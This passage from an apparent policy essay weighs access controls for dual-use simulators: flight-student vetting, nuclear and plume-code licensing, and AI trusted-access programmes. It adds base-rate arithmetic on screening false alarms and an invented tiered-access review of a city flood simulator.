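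*WorldPager* (Liu and Xue, 2026) shows how a limit on session length can disappear without any improvement in the model. Liu and Xue used Matrix-Game 2.0, an older open model, on a computer with one gaming graphics card and 32 GB of memory. To keep a place looking the same when the user returns to it, the model stores data about every stretch of video it generates, and these data filled the computer's memory after 45 seconds. Liu and Xue compressed the data and moved the older parts to an ordinary solid-state drive. Because the user's controls determine where the camera will point next, the program could fetch the right data while the model was still drawing the previous stretch. They also had to extend the model's built-in limit of 4.3 minutes. The computer then generated 37.5 minutes of continuous video, although this took 63 minutes.

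These models are comparable to Genie as renderers, but steady images do not show that the physics is accurate. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a rival model that lets users write a scene's physical rules and type in events such as "a room flooding with water".

Denying a user access to Genie prevents little if they want a long walk through an imaginary station, but more if they want realistic people or lack the skill to install an open model. The owner of a real station can still protect the station's plans, whichever world model an attacker uses.

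### Vetting flight students

For more than twenty years, the United States has screened people before simulator training. After September 11, Congress required background checks on foreign nationals who wanted to learn to fly large aircraft, and later extended the checks to smaller ones. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the scheme. Its 2004 rule defined flight training as instruction "in an aircraft or aircraft simulator", so the checks also cover students who train only in a simulator.

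A flight-training candidate gives the TSA fingerprints, passport details and information about the planned training, and the agency checks for links to terrorism and crime. For aircraft above 12,500 pounds, it normally has 30 days to object before lessons start. Since a 2024 revision, one approval can last up to five years. American citizens only have to prove their citizenship. The scheme does not cover software people run at home.

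A check of this kind finds only what is already on file. None of the four September 11 pilots was on a US watch list when he trained, so searching those lists would probably have cleared them all. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that some foreign applicants for US pilot's certificates did not appear in the TSA's vetting records. It also described a school near Boston where the TSA had cleared 25 students who were in the country illegally, because the check did not then establish immigration status.

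Asking applicants what they want a simulator for, and having someone in the same profession read the answers, may catch people a list would miss, as instructors did in August 2001. Zacarias Moussaoui, who had failed to qualify on small planes, arrived that month at a Minnesota school for Boeing 747 simulator sessions. The staff saw that his request made no sense for a student at his level and told the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and officers arrested him within days on an immigration charge. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. This is only one case, though, and other instructors trained the September 11 pilots without raising an alarm that stopped them.

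### Nuclear codes and hazard plumes

MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulates the paths of individual neutrons and other particles through materials. Engineers use it to design shielding and reactors, and hospitals use it to study radiation doses. A distribution centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory issues each licence to a named person, who must state their employer, citizenship and purpose. Licence holders may not pass the program to colleagues, who must apply for their own licences.

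Under the named licence, the government knows who holds a copy of MCNP, but it can't see what people calculate on their own computers. The licence also doesn't restrict substitutes. Anyone can download OpenMC, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or Geant4, from a collaboration based at the CERN physics laboratory, and both perform similar particle calculations. The main advantage of MCNP for applicants is its long record of comparison with experiments. A student who is refused a copy can still learn the physics. When a government shares copies, it gives up some control over the code it has tested most.

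Several programs predict how a toxic cloud spreads, and they serve different users. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency limits its program, HPAC, mainly to government users and their contractors. ALOHA, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the EPA, is free to everyone because fire departments need it when a tanker overturns.

NOAA's HYSPLIT program falls between the two. For years the agency has offered a public version that can't calculate plume concentrations with forecast weather, while registered users get the complete version. A student can model smoke concentrations from last year's fires without registering, but must register to forecast tomorrow's. This restriction is unusually narrow, but it can't stop someone from using another plume program.

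Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps the tool in-house. During an emergency, its specialists run the calculation and send maps to the officials in charge. A small fire department gets expert results without installing anything, and the laboratory knows who asked. This works because emergencies are rare, but a planning office that wanted to compare two hundred evacuation routes would soon overwhelm the staff.

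### Trusted access in cybersecurity and biology

AI developers have begun to run similar schemes for abilities that help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply on behalf of a security team. When OpenAI's systems flagged a request as risky, they could send it to a less capable model until the user had verified. An honest programmer flagged by mistake could keep working, though more slowly, which is much milder than losing an account. Verified users still had to follow rules against making malware or testing other people's systems without permission.

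In April 2026 Anthropic gave organisations, not individuals, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. About 50 companies and other bodies that maintain important software received it, so they could repair flaws before others had a comparable tool. Bloomberg reported the same month that a small group had reached the model without permission through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Every approved organisation adds staff, suppliers and passwords, so more people could gain access than the list of organisations suggests.

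OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science researchers alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI considers each applicant's laboratory safety, security and intended use. Approved users get detailed answers to questions that the ordinary version does not answer, but help with making weapons remains blocked. Developers of biological design tools have used tiered access similarly.

These programmes rely on employers, such as a hospital laboratory or a bank, that are easy to identify and locate and have something to lose. But a flood simulator may also be useful to a parish council, a volunteer rescue group or a worried resident living below a dam. A scheme that recognises only large institutions will shut them out.

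### How many honest users a screen flags

Screening large numbers of people for a very rare intention produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a service has 100,000 users, one of whom is malicious, and that its screen wrongly flags 2% of honest users. It flags about

$$0.02 \times 99{,}999 \approx 2{,}000$$

honest people. If it also has a 90% chance of flagging the malicious one, the probability that a flagged user is malicious is

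$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of users who are malicious, $d$ the chance of detecting one and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Here that comes to about 1 in 2,200. Better screens improve the odds slowly:

| False-alarm rate | Honest users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

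At half an hour each, 2,000 reviews would take one person about six months. The staff would see only honest users for weeks at a time, so they would tend to get into the habit of approving everybody.

A second check on the flagged users helps if it uses different evidence. If it has the same error rates as the screen and its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, 40 honest users remain flagged and the chance of catching the malicious one falls from 90% to 81%. A human reviewer who reads the same log that triggered the alarm will tend to repeat the screen's mistakes.

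The figures get worse when a service screens every request. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, a planner who makes 50 has about a 5% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

Screening may still be worthwhile. Suppose each false alarm costs an honest user $100 in lost time, or $200,000 in all, and a successful attack would do $2 billion of harm. Screening is then worth the cost if using the simulator would raise the malicious user's chance of success by more than about 1 in 9,000. Requiring applicants to give their names may also deter some attackers from applying, a benefit the table doesn't include.

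The arithmetic does rule out treating a flag as proof. The response should only slightly inconvenience an honest person, such as a question about the project or a day's delay on one map layer. Banning someone or calling the police requires other evidence.

### One simulator through the whole review

In this invented example, a river city of 300,000 people has built a simulator of floods and evacuations. It combines a free flood code, a public terrain survey, phone-location data and the city's own records of 60 floodgates and pumps. An AI agent sets up runs from typed requests, and a world model turns the results into street scenes for training drivers. Residents want to see the simulator's maps, a hospital wants to test its own evacuation, and a university wants access to the whole system.

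**Accuracy.** Engineers test the simulator on two past floods that were not used to tune it. Its predictions are usually within 15 centimetres for depth and 20 minutes for arrival time. For one real evacuation, it correctly identified the worst junctions but predicted that the streets would clear in six hours, and they took nine. No gate has ever failed, so forecasts of gate failures rest on equations. The reviewers decide that the simulator can rank failures well enough to matter, even if its figures are inaccurate. The street scenes contain made-up shopfronts and kerbs, which makes them unsuitable for planning.

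**Misuse.** The simulator lets users choose which equipment fails, and its search function looks for the combination of failures that floods the most homes. An attacker could use these features to choose targets, but would still have to reach and disable guarded equipment, which the simulator doesn't help with.

**Added risk.** A state agency runs one trial for several cities, asking 80 civil engineers in four groups of 20 to find the most damaging equipment failures in an invented town. Without the equipment records, two engineers succeed with free tools and three with the simulator. With the records, eight succeed with free tools and sixteen with the simulator. The groups are too small to detect modest effects, but the records clearly need more protection than the software.

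**Law.** The simulator doesn't model any military item, so it is probably on neither US export list. The state's public-records law exempts details of infrastructure weaknesses from disclosure, but not ordinary flood maps. A neighbouring town is in another state, whose law has no such exemption, so the city decides to let the town's staff see results without sending them the equipment records.

**Benefits and costs.** The reviewers assume that a successful attack would do $1.5 billion of harm and apply the break-even formula. A panel of engineers and police estimated for them how much open access would raise the yearly chance of an attack, without accounting for substitutes.

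| Item | Yearly cost of restricting it | Share attackers can get elsewhere | Break-even increase | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood maps | $760,000 | 80% | 1 in 395 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Runs with chosen equipment failures | $75,000 | 10% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

Publishing the maps would still be justified, though only barely, if the true figure were five times the panel's highest. The case for restricting the runs is weaker because the break-even point lies within the panel's range. That point is near the low end, so restriction is justified unless the true figure is close to the panel's lowest.

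Verified users could have the search function along with the other runs, so the comparison here is between that and offering it only in a secure room. The room costs $60,000 a year and pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 25,000. The panel thinks the room would lower that chance by about 1 in 10,000.

Residents can act on a flood map within an afternoon, but only the city can repair a gate. The city also has a self-interested reason for secrecy, because the records show that it has neglected some pumps. The reviewers therefore ask an independent engineer to confirm what is sensitive, and require the city to publish the number of overdue repairs without naming the sites.

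**Decision.** The city adopts three tiers.

| Tier | Who | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Flood maps, arrival times, escape routes, an address lookup, and the software with an invented town |
| Verified | About 400 planners, hospital staff, neighbouring officials and researchers | Hosted runs with chosen failures, without the equipment records |
| Secure room | Six engineers and the independent reviewer | The equipment records and the search function |

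The public maps have to cover gate failures without showing which gate matters most. The city does this by publishing, for every place $x$, the greatest depth that any single failure would cause:

$$D(x) = \max_k d_k(x)$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the depth at place $x$ if item $k$ fails. A resident needs $D(x)$ to decide where to go, but does not need to know which $k$ produces it. The method hides less where only one gate protects a district, and the independent engineer checks those districts one by one.

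Training scenes carry a visible label, since an unlabelled video of a flooded high street could start a real panic.

**Logging.** The service records who ran what and which results they downloaded. Two auditors can read the logs, and the city deletes them after 18 months. A verified user could run each failure on its own in just 60 runs, which would reveal the ranking that the secure room is supposed to protect. Running every pair would take 1,770. After a user runs 20 different failures in a month, the service pauses and a member of staff phones to ask about the work. A hospital rarely needs more than five. If 2% of honest users reach this limit in a year, staff will make eight phone calls.

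A refused applicant gets written reasons within ten working days. Three people who took no part in the refusal hear any appeal within 30 days. During a flood warning, a duty officer can approve 72 hours of access for a rescue group by phone and check its details afterwards. Each year, the city also surveys downstream organisations that have never applied.

**Reconsideration.** The scheme runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027. If officials have not renewed it by then, the limits on verified users lapse, but the secure room's rules continue for another six months because nobody could take back the equipment records once they leaked. The city will review the scheme sooner if someone publishes an equally accurate simulator, staff add new site data, records leak, or the agent learns to set up searches that the reviewers did not test. It will also review the scheme when crews finish repairing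 the neglected pumps, because some of the protected information will then be out of date.
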